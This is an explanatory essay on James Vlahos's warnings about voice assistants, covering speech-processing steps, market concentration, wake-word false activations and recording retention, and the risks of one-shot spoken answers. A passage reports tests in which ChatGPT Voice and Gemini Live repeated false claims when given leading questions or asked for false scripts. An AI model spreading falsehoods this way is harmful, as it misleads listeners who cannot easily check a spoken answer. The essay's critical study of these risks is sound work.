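# James Vlahos on the risks of voice assistants: privacy, persuasion and the single spoken answer

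## Vlahos's argument, how voice assistants work, and who runs them

James Vlahos is an American journalist and the author of *Talk to Me* (2019), a book about voice assistants, which are programs such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri that take spoken requests and reply aloud. The book covers the assistants' history, their technology, and their likely effects on users. Vlahos calls the arrival of voice computing "a watershed moment in human history", and much of his forecast is favourable. But he also warns that assistants put microphones in the home, give more power to a few large companies, encourage people to grow attached to machines, and replace a page of sources with one spoken answer.

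Vlahos studied journalism at the University of Oregon and has written for WIRED, The New York Times, GQ and Popular Science. His interest in chatbots goes back to a Commodore PET computer in the 1980s, according to *James Vlahos of Hereafter AI Discusses Avatars That Preserve the Memories* (2020), a podcast page from the trade site Voicebot. It revived in 2015, when he reported for The New York Times Magazine on Hello Barbie, a talking doll from the toymaker Mattel.

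Vlahos's next project was about his father. In 2016 the family learned that his father had stage IV lung cancer, and Vlahos recorded his father's life story over nearly a dozen sessions. The transcripts ran to more than 90,000 words on 203 single-spaced pages. Nobody was likely to read them for pleasure, so he turned them into a chatbot, the "Dadbot", with over 3,000 lines of scripted dialogue and audio clips of his father singing and telling jokes. In *How Voice Computing Will Change Your Life*, an article that Consumer Reports ran the week the book was released, Vlahos describes the Dadbot as a help to memory and nothing like a replacement for his father.

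Later in 2019 Vlahos founded HereAfter AI, which lets customers make a similar chatbot of a real person. *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* lists it among a small but growing group of "digital afterlife" firms. Vlahos therefore has a financial stake in people's willingness to talk to machines. This makes his warnings more credible, because they go against his interest, and his reassurances slightly less so. Even so, he has limits, and wrote in the Consumer Reports article that meeting a dead parent through virtual-reality goggles would be "far more realism than I would ever want".

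*Talk to Me* has three parts, titled Competition, Innovation and Revolution. The first follows the race between Amazon, Google, Apple and others to put their assistants into as many devices as possible. The second explains the technology, and the third covers its consequences. *Conversational computing* (strategy+business, 2019) recommended the book to executives as a guide to how voice might disrupt their companies, and most of the passages it quotes are enthusiastic.

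The hopeful half of Vlahos's thesis is that speech makes computers adapt to people, who have always had to adapt to computers by typing, clicking and swiping. "With voice, computers are finally doing it our way," he writes. In *Writer James Vlahos explains how voice computing will change the way we live*, an interview with The Verge, he said that phones and desktops would become less important as people spoke to tiny microphones around them. He also expected people to "hand more centralized authority to Big Tech", and described a "dark scenario" in which digital friends crowd out human ones. But he thought it unfair to single out voice devices as worse for privacy than smartphones.

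### From a question to a spoken reply

Suppose someone asks an Amazon Echo, "What is the weather tomorrow?" The Echo is a smart speaker, a household loudspeaker with microphones and a voice assistant. The device itself does little beyond waiting for its wake word, "Alexa", and then sending sound over the internet to Amazon's data centres. Vlahos divides what follows into four steps.

Automatic speech recognition comes first and turns sound into words. The microphone picks up vibrations in the air, the device converts them into numbers, and a statistical model estimates the words, using what it has learned from the speech of millions of earlier customers. Context narrows the possibilities, as Johan Schalkwyk, an engineering vice president at Google, explained to Dumaine (2018) in *It Might Get Loud*. Google's English vocabulary held 5 million words, and picking the right one without context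 is extremely hard. After the words "What's the weather in", however, the next word is almost certainly a place, which leaves only about 30,000 candidates. Google's error rate in speech recognition fell from 23% in 2013 to 4.9% in May 2017 (Fortune, 2017), which is a large part of why the products became usable.

The software then has to work out what the speaker wants, a step called natural-language understanding. It classifies the sentence as a request for a forecast, picks out the date, and takes the unstated town from the device's settings. People can phrase the same request in many ways. Dumaine gives the example of a microwave oven, which one owner might tell to "reheat my food" and another to "nuke the food for two minutes"; the software has to match both to one command. Once the request is in a standard form, the assistant can fetch the figures from a weather service.

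The third step, natural-language generation, puts those figures into a sentence. In 2019 this usually meant filling in a template that a writer had prepared, with gaps for the temperature and the chance of rain. The last step, speech synthesis, turns the sentence into sound. When Vlahos asked Google Assistant to phone a restaurant and book a table, the synthetic voice mispronounced his name, and the hostess wrote down a reservation for "Yasmine Bauhaus".

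On an Echo of that period, all four steps ran on Amazon's remote computers. The steps worked well for short factual questions but badly for conversation. Mari Ostendorf, a speech researcher at the University of Washington, told Dumaine that the field had gone from the biplane to the jet but had not reached the rocket. Amazon had offered $1 million to any team whose software could chat coherently with people for 20 minutes, and nobody had won it when strategy+business reviewed the book.

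Large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on vast amounts of text and compose their own replies, have since removed that limit. Vlahos saw the beginnings of this and told The Verge about neural networks that learned from film subtitles and Reddit threads how one person tends to answer another, then produced unscripted lines. A single model can now both interpret a request and compose the reply, without a fixed list of requests or reply templates. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, could also take in and produce speech directly, which combined the four steps into one. Siegler, a technology writer, thought the launch gave a glimpse of voice finally working, and that the advance in presentation was as big as the technical one.

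Amazon's equivalent is Alexa+, a version of Alexa that uses generative AI. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026) describes its Japanese launch in October 2026, where a presenter asked it about the sights of Shizuoka, had it look for free weekends in July, and asked what to take on a mountain climb. The presenter then asked for rainwear recommendations, had Alexa+ put the second item in a shopping cart, and requested a restaurant table for four. Unlike in the weather example, several of these requests depended on earlier ones. A language model alone cannot order a raincoat, book a table or look up tomorrow's temperature. It has to be connected to outside services, such as a shop, a calendar or a booking service, and the company behind the assistant decides which ones.

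### Why the design favours a few companies

A voice assistant device can be simple because the hard work is done on distant computers. Vlahos points out that anything with a microphone and Wi-Fi can use this remote "brain". A headphone maker does not need to know about speech recognition. By late 2018, Jabra had put Alexa in headphones, and BMW, Ford and Toyota had put it in cars. Facebook's Portal, a home device that competed with the Echo, also ran on Alexa.

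Very few firms could build the AI behind a voice assistant. The investment analyst Gene Munster estimated for Dumaine that the technology giants together spent more than $5 billion a year on voice recognition, about a tenth of their research budgets. Amazon alone had over 10,000 people working on Alexa. Data widened these companies' lead over other firms. Fortune explained in 2017 that the more people talked to the assistants, the more recordings the companies had for improving them, and people talked more to better assistants.

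Small companies invented important parts of the technology, but large ones bought those companies. Steve Jobs called Dag Kittlaus, the head of the start-up Siri Inc., 37 days in a row in 2010 before Kittlaus agreed to sell it to Apple for a reported $150 million to $200 million. Amazon bought Evi, British entrepreneur William Tunstall-Pedoe's company, and built Alexa's question answering on its technology.

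The buyers could also afford to lose money on hardware. In the 2017 holiday season, Amazon sold its smallest speaker, the Echo Dot, for $29. One research firm estimated that the parts cost more than that. Amazon hoped to earn the money back through Prime, its subscription service. Google wanted more data for its advertising business, and Apple wanted to tie its devices together. All three were becoming platform companies, whose assistants ran on many makers' devices or carried other firms' services. A 2018 Atlantic article predicted that whoever cornered the smart-speaker market would lock in appliance makers, app designers and consumers.

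According to the book, in early 2018 Amazon had about 75% of the smart speakers in the United States, Alexa worked in 4,000 products from 1,200 companies, and Google Assistant was available on 400 million devices. Amazon's lead was smaller worldwide. Dumaine cites an estimate from the research firm Canalys that gave Amazon 42% of the market for connected speakers and Google 34%, together about three-quarters, with Google recently selling more. *How creepy is your smart speaker?*, in The Economist, put global sales at 86.2 million in a year, more than double the year before. Amazon was weaker on phones, because Siri and Google Assistant came with nearly every new handset, whereas a customer who wanted Alexa had to install an app and open it.

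Amazon's strong position lets it steer shoppers toward its own products. Rohit Prasad, then Amazon's head scientist for Alexa, told Dumaine that if a customer asked for batteries and had never bought any before, "we will suggest Amazon's brand, of course." Vlahos reported concern about this influence, quoting the investor Adam Marchick: "You're buying what Amazon tells you to buy." In 2018 the influence was still mostly potential. Only 8% of book buyers in a survey had used an Echo to buy a book, and Amazon said it was not using Alexa data to sell advertisements.

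### The market in 2026

Amazon still runs a large voice assistant business. In October 2026 it announced five new home devices, including a bedside clock and a 16-inch display (Amazon, 2026). The same month it introduced three sizes of tablet, starting at $229. In *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets*, Keith (2026) calls Alexa+ the core of each one. The old commercial logic still applies. In Japan, Alexa+ will cost 3,000 yen a month after a free trial, or nothing extra for Prime members. Amazon's Japanese managers said at the launch that customers there had exchanged words with Alexa nearly 30 billion times in three years. That is about 27 million times a day in Japan, compared with 130 million questions a day worldwide in 2018. The managers' examples of ordinary use were alarms, weather, music and light switches, which is close to the list Vlahos gave in 2019.

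The other companies' assistants have changed more. Microsoft withdrew Cortana from Windows in 2023. Google has been replacing Google Assistant with Gemini, its large language model. Apple had an assistant on the iPhone before any of its rivals had a smart speaker. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that a more capable Siri would be based on Gemini models. OpenAI, which Vlahos had no reason to treat as a contender in *Talk to Me*, offers spoken conversation through ChatGPT.

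Despite OpenAI's arrival, I think the concentration Vlahos feared remains, but it is now split into two layers, the AI behind an assistant and the route by which it reaches customers. In 2018 the same company normally supplied both. Now Apple has the phones but uses Google's models, and Amazon said when it announced Alexa+ in 2025 that it would use Anthropic's Claude alongside its own models. OpenAI has models but no phone operating system, so iPhone users have to go and find its app, the same handicap Munster saw in Alexa. New firms have started supplying the AI, but Apple, Google and Amazon still largely control the route to customers, and Google is now strong in both layers.

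Control of the route matters more once an assistant can act as well as answer. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping assistant had more than 400 million users in a year, while Amazon blocked the AI of a competitor, Meta. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called outside shopping agents "still not great, nor more convenient". That may be true, but Amazon has an interest in saying so, and customers cannot easily test the claim if the rival agent is blocked. The 400 million figure covers only shopping help, so it doesn't show how many people talk to Alexa at home.

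Competition law has begun to reach assistants, mostly through search and phones. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default. His remedies ruling of September 2025 forbids exclusive distribution contracts for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. He evidently did not want Google to repeat with assistants what it had done with search. Google must also share some search data with competitors, which could help a newcomer that lacks an index of the web. But Google can still pay for placement if the deal is not exclusive, and it was allowed to keep Chrome.

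The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest technology platforms, lists virtual assistants among the services it can regulate. A company whose assistant falls under the Act has to let users change the defaults that steer them to its own products. When the European Commission chose the first services to regulate, in September 2023, it included Apple's and Google's phone operating systems but not Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant. Apple and Google must, among other things, give outside developers access to the same phone features that their own services use. That access may help a company like OpenAI more than a rule about assistants would, since the microphone, the side button and the lock screen are all on the phone.

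## What the microphones record and who can hear it

Vlahos is calmer about microphones in the home than many people who write about them. He told The Verge that privacy concerns were "very, very real", but that a company willing to abuse its access to his home could do so just as well through his computer. The one difference he acknowledged was that people use voice devices in the kitchen and living room.

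He also worried about what people might tell a machine. In the Consumer Reports article, Vlahos asked whether people should trust technology companies with confidences about their mental health, given the industry's "sloppiness" with consumer data. The companies have a motive to gather such material. A passage of the book quoted in strategy+business lists collecting data and profiting from it among the new things that voice lets a business do. How far either worry is justified depends first on what a device sends out of the house.

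### From the microphone to the company's servers

The microphones in a smart speaker stay on because the device has to analyse sound to recognise its wake word. The sound goes into a small temporary store called a ring buffer, where new audio keeps overwriting old, so the device doesn't keep a recording of everything. On Apple's mobile devices, according to the company's engineers, a low-power processor scans the audio for "Siri" or "Hey Siri" and discards anything else.

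This always-on detector has to be very simple, or it would use too much power. Usually, the simple detector reacts to anything that might be the wake word, and a better one then checks. In *Robust Wake-up Word Detection by Two-stage Multi-resolution Ensembles*, López, Luque and colleagues (2023) built a detector whose first stage needs 144,400 operations, while running their stronger model continuously would take 456.6 million, about 3,000 times as many.

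Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, took control of an Amazon Echo and decrypted its traffic to work out what it does. The Echo's detector scored each possible wake word from 0 to 1. Below 0.57, the device sent no audio. Above 0.57, its light came on and it began to upload sound, including about half a second from before the wake word. Amazon's servers then ran their own, more powerful detector on the recording. If that detector found no wake word, the servers sent the Echo a command to stop, and the light went out after a second or two. By then Amazon had received at least one or two seconds of sound. If the second detector also found the wake word, the upload continued and the servers transcribed and answered the request.

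Schönherr and colleagues found that the Echo sent microphone audio only while its light was on, and network traffic suggested the same for every other assistant they tested except one. The exception, a speaker from the Chinese company Xiaomi, seemed to upload audio without turning on its light when a sound almost matched the wake word.

### How often devices start recording by mistake

If a company sets the threshold high, its device ignores some people who say the wake word. If the company sets it low, the device sometimes starts recording when nobody has said the wake word, which is called a false activation. *Handling the Alignment for Wake Word Detection* (2023) describes this as a trade-off in which reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

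Companies have a reason to tolerate false activations, since customers get annoyed when they have to say "Alexa" three times but may never notice a light that comes on for two seconds. On the Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined, the threshold fell to 0.43 during music or a call, presumably because the wake word is harder to detect then. Researchers also accept some false activations. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, a 2026 wake-word paper, sets its threshold to miss as few wake words as possible while allowing up to 0.5 false alarms an hour.

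Measured rates for real products have been similar. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of Netflix shows to seven smart speakers in Boston and repeated the tests in London. They filmed the speakers' lights, captured their network traffic, and excluded every case in which a character had said the wake word. Over all the shows, a Cortana speaker and an older Echo Dot with "Echo" as its wake word had the highest rates, each with 0.40 false activations an hour. Apple's HomePod had 0.38. The highest figure for a single show was 0.95 an hour, for a Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*, which has a lot of dialogue.

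The triggers were often ordinary words or phrases, such as "I'm sorry" for a HomePod and "pickle" for an Echo. Unclear or foreign speech caused more false activations, so people who speak English with difficulty may be at greater risk of accidental recording. Most recordings were short, but a tenth of the HomePod's lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to capture a few sentences. Dubois and colleagues found no evidence that any device recorded constantly.

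Schönherr and colleagues got lower figures for some of the same products. They played 13 English-language samples of television, news and other speech, each 24 hours long, to 11 smart speakers. "Alexa" had 99 accidental triggers and Cortana 197, but Google's speaker had only 16 and the HomePod 8. The gap is probably partly because Schönherr and colleagues counted passages that set off a device again when replayed, while Dubois and colleagues averaged all the activations they saw, most of which did not recur consistently. For a typical wake word, the company's servers also failed to reject about half of the accidental triggers, though Microsoft's accepted only 8 of Cortana's 197.

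Even a low rate of false activations can produce many recordings. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a household makes 20 real requests a day and has one false activation, which at a rate of 0.4 an hour would take two and a half hours of television-like speech. About 5% of the 21 recordings the company receives would be unintended. If the household made only five requests, the share would rise to 17%. Amazon said in 2019 that it had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa. If 100 million speakers each activated falsely once a day, they would make 100 million unintended recordings daily. If the servers caught half of them, the other 50 million would still continue past the first second or two.

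### Who has heard the recordings, or asked for them

Companies have people listen to some recordings to correct the software. Amazon gives the example of a reviewer who notices that Alexa mistook a question about the weather in Austin for one about Boston. In 2019 Bloomberg reported that some Amazon employees listened to about 1,000 clips a shift, according to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*. Bonifield (2026), in *Google will settle its Assistant spying lawsuit for $68 million*, describes a report by the broadcaster VRT NWS in which workers who analysed Google's clips said they heard private conversations.

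Apple responded by pausing human review worldwide, Google paused it in the European Union, and Amazon offered a clearer way to opt out, according to a 2019 article from The Verge that techyes reposted. Amazon still uses reviewers, and its current customer guide, *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, says that they see "an extremely small sample" of interactions. The guide gives no figure, but with tens of billions of requests, even a very small percentage can be many clips.

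Police can also ask for stored recordings. In November 2015 James Bates had friends over to watch football at his house in Bentonville, Arkansas. The next morning one of them, Victor Collins, was dead in the hot tub. Scientific American's *Your Echo Is Listening* recounts that police charged Bates with murder and served Amazon with a search warrant for anything his Echo had recorded. Someone was unlikely to have made a request to Alexa during a killing, so the police were largely hoping the device had started recording by mistake. Amazon resisted at first, then handed over the data in 2017 after Bates consented. Prosecutors dropped the charge later that year. Stanley (2017), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union in *The Privacy Threat From Always-On Microphones Like the Amazon Echo*, called the case "a giant wakeup call" and warned about hackers and vendors as well as governments.

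In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a case in which the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, accused it of keeping children's voice recordings for too long. US law requires companies to delete children's data once they no longer need it. The commission also said that Amazon had kept written transcripts after parents asked it to delete their children's data. Amazon denied breaking the law. It said that it required verifiable consent from parents before enabling its children's service, and that parents could decide how long it kept recordings, if at all. If the commission was right about the transcripts, however, deleting a recording did not delete the written copy. The Independent reported that Amazon overhauled Alexa's privacy settings after the penalty.

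The evidence that voice recordings are used to target advertisements is weaker, although this is probably the fear people mention most. Google Assistant users sued Google, claiming it recorded private conversations after false activations and used them for this purpose. Google denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $68 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). A judge gave the deal preliminary approval in March 2026 and set the final hearing for October 1, as Bloomberg Tax's *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod* (2026) reported.

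Apple settled a similar case for $95 million, also without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covers unintended Siri activations between September 2014 and the end of 2024, according to Courthouse News. Customers could claim for up to five devices, at no more than $20 each. Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019, as *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit* explains. The first payments arrived in January 2026, and some recipients took them for fraud because they didn't recognize the sender's name, "Lopez Voice Assistant". Lopez was part of the settlement's label, according to MacDailyNews.

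Neither settlement proves that a company sold advertisements based on overheard conversations. A defendant may pay to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, and $95 million is a small sum for Apple. Google says that it keeps audio recordings separate from advertising, but the text of a deliberate request may still affect which advertisements a user sees, according to ExpressVPN, a company that sells privacy software. Amazon said in 2018 that it was not using Alexa data to sell advertisements, but acknowledged in 2022 that a purchase or a song requested through Alexa could inform them.

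### What Alexa keeps in 2026

Until March 2025, owners of three Echo models could set the device to process their requests itself and send no audio to Amazon. The models were the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, according to The Washington Times (2025). Amazon withdrew the setting on March 28, as it launched Alexa+, and moved these customers to one called "Don't save recordings". It said its generative AI features needed the processing power of its data centres. Amazon told Popular Science that it was concentrating on the privacy controls customers used most, and that they could still choose not to save recordings.

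Nothing changed for most Echo owners, because their devices had always sent every request to Amazon. Owners who had chosen to keep their voice recordings at home lost out, because under the old setting Amazon never received their recordings and they did not have to trust it to delete them.

Even with "Don't save" on, Amazon keeps a transcript of each request until the chat has been inactive for 30 days, although it deletes the audio after processing, according to Amazon's *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically*. The transcript omits tone of voice and background noise but keeps the words, which are usually the sensitive part. Customers can delete transcripts sooner by hand. The setting also disables voice ID, which lets Alexa recognise who is speaking. Customers who want to keep voice ID can instead have Amazon delete recordings and transcripts after 3 or 18 months, though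 voice ID may stop working once the recordings it relies on are deleted.

After a customer deletes recordings and transcripts, Amazon may keep files the customer shared with Alexa, records of products the customer searched for, and a log of what Alexa did in response to requests. It may also go on using AI models that it trained on the deleted data. Alexa+ gives Amazon more to store because it remembers preferences and handles shopping. Deletion is also less convenient with Alexa+. Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History* notes that users of the older Alexa can enable a command such as "Delete everything I said today", but that this does not work with Alexa+.

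Alexa+ also relies less on the wake word. When a customer joins, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode on compatible devices, which lets people make another request without repeating "Alexa". Customers can switch the mode off. A visual indicator shows when a follow-up request is possible. The mode makes conversation easier, but during those moments the device has to determine from the speech itself whether someone is talking to it, and the false-activation rates from 2020 do not cover mistakes of that kind.

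Some wearable devices have no wake word. Bee, a start-up that Amazon agreed to buy in July 2025, makes a wristband that listens to its wearer's conversations through the day and turns them into summaries and reminders. Bee said at the time that it did not store the audio, but it did store what its software had learned from it, so deleting the audio removes less of the information than it would on an Echo.

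### Are smart speakers worse than phones?

Many technology writers think the fear of smart speakers is exaggerated. Andy Ihnatko told WGBH (2020) that researchers had found no basis for the idea that the devices secretly record conversations for marketing. The measurements support that, but his claim that it was "technically not feasible" for a speaker to record except during a command is too strong, because speakers also record during false activations.

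The Economist agreed with Vlahos and argued in 2019 that smartphones are "even worse". People carry them everywhere, including to bed, and a phone has a GPS chip and motion sensors as well as a microphone. Governments have used phones for eavesdropping. In 2006, US federal agents got permission to turn a mobile phone into a "roving bug", according to Literary Hub. An Echo has a button that cuts the power to its microphones, but few phones do. The lawsuits also fit this view, because the case against Google was about smartphones and Apple's settlement covered Siri devices of every kind.

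Vlahos was right that the phone is the greater risk in terms of how much a company or a spy agency could learn about one person. But his remark about the kitchen and living room deserves more weight than he gave it. Apple designed the iPhone to check who is saying "Hey Siri" and reject anyone but its owner, whereas a smart speaker is meant to respond to anyone in the room. When a speaker starts by mistake, it may record a guest or a child, who can't delete the clip without access to the owner's account.

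## What is lost when an assistant gives one answer

Vlahos made his fullest case about knowledge in a 2019 WIRED essay adapted from *Talk to Me*. The essay is about the one-shot answer, a single reply given instead of a list of sources. He told The Verge that asking an "oracle" is really convenient, but he worried that people would stop browsing and comparing, and would leave it to a company like Google "to tell us what is true".

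### How True Knowledge answered a question

Vlahos traces one-shot answers to William Tunstall-Pedoe, whose company Amazon bought for Alexa. In the late 1990s, Tunstall-Pedoe began work on True Knowledge, software meant to replace lists of links with direct answers. *True Knowledge* (Tunstall-Pedoe, 2010) describes how the software worked.

The software stored facts in a knowledge graph, a database that records how things are related. For example, it linked "Big Ben" to "London" with the relation "is located in". By February 2010 the graph held 240 million facts about 8 million things.

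When someone typed "What is the capital of France?", the software compared the sentence with about 1,200 templates to identify the type of question. It then looked up the possible meanings of the words. "France" can mean a country or a football team, but the software had a stored fact that only governed areas have capitals, so it ruled out the team. Then it searched for whatever had the relation "is the capital of" to the country.

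The software derived many of its answers from stored facts, using about 1,500 rules. For example, it could infer that Big Ben is in the United Kingdom because Big Ben is in London and London is in the United Kingdom. It could also work out that a bat is not a bird from stored facts about classes of animals.

True Knowledge could display the facts behind an answer, so a system that gives only one answer can still show what it is based on. But Tunstall-Pedoe estimated, partly by guesswork, that True Knowledge could handle only 17% of the answerable questions that come up in daily life, and that it needed only more facts to handle another 36%. Amazon now owns his patent for an *Enhanced knowledge repository* (2016).

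### Why speech forces a choice

Google has a knowledge graph too, but many of its direct answers are featured snippets, which are passages that Google extracts from web pages and shows above its other search results. Marketers call this spot "position zero." True Knowledge could check a new fact against the others it held, but a snippet's accuracy depends on whether Google's ranking software picked a good page.

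In *Amazon Is Crowdsourcing Alexa's Answers. Smart Tactic or a Questionable Move?*, Morris (2019) reports that Google Assistant drew on search results, snippets and the knowledge graph. Amazon had no comparable search engine, so it invited the public to answer questions that Alexa could not. One was "What is a piglet titus?", probably a mishearing of "What is epiglottitis?"

Google wrote in 2018 that featured snippets "aren't meant as a sole source of information", because the usual links appear below them. It also acknowledged that ten links don't work as well for voice. Reading out ten results of 30 words each would take two minutes at 150 words a minute, and a listener can't skim them or skip ahead. Low (2018) reposted a Recode article in which a shopper who types "black shirt" sees 50 results, while one who asks a speaker for a black shirt hears about one or two.

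Amazon presented the single answer as an advantage. Rohit Prasad told Fortune that people have to choose when they use a search engine, whereas Alexa "tells you the answer". An Echo with a screen can show alternatives while it speaks, so the problem is worst on a speaker without a screen, or when the user is driving or cooking.

### Wrong answers that sound right

Vlahos gives an example of a bad one-shot answer. People who asked Google how the ancient Romans told the time at night got a snippet about sundials. Google explained that its software had fallen back on an answer to the more common question of how Romans told the time at all. The page it quoted also mentioned water clocks, the correct answer. Anyone could notice that sundials need the sun, but only someone at a computer, not someone listening to a voice assistant, could click through to the page and find the right answer.

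Google defended its snippets by citing an outside test that found 97.4% of snippets and similar answers accurate. An error rate of about one in 38 is good for trivia but less reassuring for medical questions.

People seem inclined to believe what an assistant tells them. In *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (2021), a study of people talking to Alexa, participants accepted most of what they heard, including false statements. One woman asked Alexa several times who held the Seattle Mariners' home run record, and when it couldn't find the answer, she concluded that the information didn't exist.

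*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* reports two experiments that compared speech with text. Participants judged accurate and partly inaccurate information from a voice agent, a text chatbot or a static encyclopedia page. They were better at spotting errors on the static page than with either kind of agent. The conversational format therefore seems to make errors harder to spot, even in text. However, participants only watched or listened to someone else's supposed exchange, so the effect could be larger or smaller in ordinary use.

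The obvious reply to Vlahos is that the technology will improve, and in some respects it has. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested the voice assistants ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Alexa+ for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They gave each assistant 20 false claims in three forms: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request for a radio script presenting it as fact. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* gives the results by type of prompt.

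| Spoken assistant | Neutral question | Leading question | Request for a false script |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Voice | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Gemini Live | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Alexa+ | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two columns matter most for Vlahos's argument, because someone who asks for a false script is not being misled. Each cell covers 20 prompts, so 5% is a single failure. Alexa+ had no failures in 60 prompts, but NewsGuard did not count refusals as failures, and the true failure rate could still be nearly 5%.

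Text chatbots have done worse on some practical questions. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, researchers asked seven AI services, including Google's AI summaries, common voter questions. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the study, which NPR covered (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

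Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it got comparable results on the website.

Schaul and Duncan (2026) reported in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* that The Washington Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses across the country. The chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. The chatbots gave these answers in writing. Spoken versions would be no more accurate and would be harder to check against a link.

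### Sources that nobody hears

Vlahos objected that spoken answers name their sources vaguely or not at all. Google said in 2018 that its assistant named the source page aloud and put a link in the Google Home app. This is better than naming no source, but the user has to pick up a phone, open the app and find the link. In the Alexa study, the researchers saw only one participant doubt a source that Alexa had named.

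Written answers are easier to check, but their sources may be poor or may not support the text. In a 2026 study covered by CyberScoop, chatbots linked to a state election website less than 40% of the time. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above many search results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports this finding and adds that only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated.

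One experiment suggests that listeners are less passive than Vlahos feared. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, participants considered restaurants with some information missing. Some saw screenshots from the review site Yelp, and others read or heard a conversation with Google Assistant. Those who got the conversation were more critical of a restaurant when information was withheld, and more likely to remember that it was missing. But they could tell it was missing because someone in the conversation had asked for it, whereas a person who hears one side of a dispute may not know that another exists.

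### One answer to a disputed question

Some questions have several defensible answers, and a single answer can give the impression that there is only one. Google admitted in 2018 that people who searched "are reptiles good pets" and "are reptiles bad pets" got contradictory snippets. Its software favoured pages that matched the wording of the question, so each group got an answer that agreed with them.

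Spoken answers showed the same weakness. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) describes an audit of Alexa's answers about the news, in which small changes in phrasing significantly changed the source and relevance of the reply. Another audit in the review found that Google Assistant and Siri handled questions about vaccines reasonably well, while Alexa understood fewer of them and was less likely to use authoritative sources. Both audits predate assistants built on large language models.

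Google often gives inconsistent answers to the same search. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. When an AI Overview and a featured snippet appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. A reader can see the conflict on a screen, but a voice assistant that read out only one of the answers would hide it.

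Google's proposed remedy was to show more than one snippet, and Microsoft's search engine Bing had already started giving two views on some disputed questions. This would also work in speech, because two short answers take only a few seconds longer than one. The difficulty is that a company has to decide which questions are disputed. The question of keeping reptiles as pets deserves two answers, for example, but the shape of the Earth does not.

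Conversation does not necessarily expose people to more views. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao had people research political questions with either ordinary web search or a chatbot. The chatbot users asked more questions that leaned toward what they already believed. The experiment used text, but people could also ask a voice assistant follow-up questions that favor their existing beliefs.

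### Companies as judges of truth

When an assistant gives only one answer, somebody has to choose it. Vlahos told The Verge that this gives Google "enormous gatekeeper power", and that concentrated control of information is rarely good for democracy. He expected the debate to move from fake news to censorship, because a company that offers only one answer has a strong reason to keep junk out, and people would then ask why it gets to decide what counts as fact.

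In 2017, Google's snippets included the statement that "women are evil" and a story that Barack Obama was planning a coup. Google responded by giving the people who rate its results more examples of low-quality pages, and by sometimes showing no snippet. Few people would object to losing those two snippets, but the public has little say in how far such filtering goes. Amazon attributes the accuracy of Alexa+ partly to agreements with the Associated Press, Reuters, The New York Times and more than 200 local newspapers. Listeners get more reliable news as a result, but Amazon chooses which publishers it comes from.

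An answer selected by software can also be more accurate than an unfiltered list. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the search engines' ordinary links, while the AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. The links were hard to beat because NPR counted a search engine as failing only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The test covered only English text.

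NPR also describes a study in *Nature* in which AI models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attributed this to the government's control of Chinese-language media. Vlahos wrote mainly about the power of the company that picks the answer, but whoever can fill the web with one account of events also has some of that power.

### The habit of checking

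The best evidence on whether people check less comes from on-screen searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* tracked the browsing of 900 consenting US adults during March 2025. Of their 68,879 different Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source in the summary on only 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of those without.

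The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google produces them more often for questions and long searches, and some of those searches might not have led to a click even without a summary. Pew also collected the results pages in April, after the searches took place, so some users may have seen different pages.

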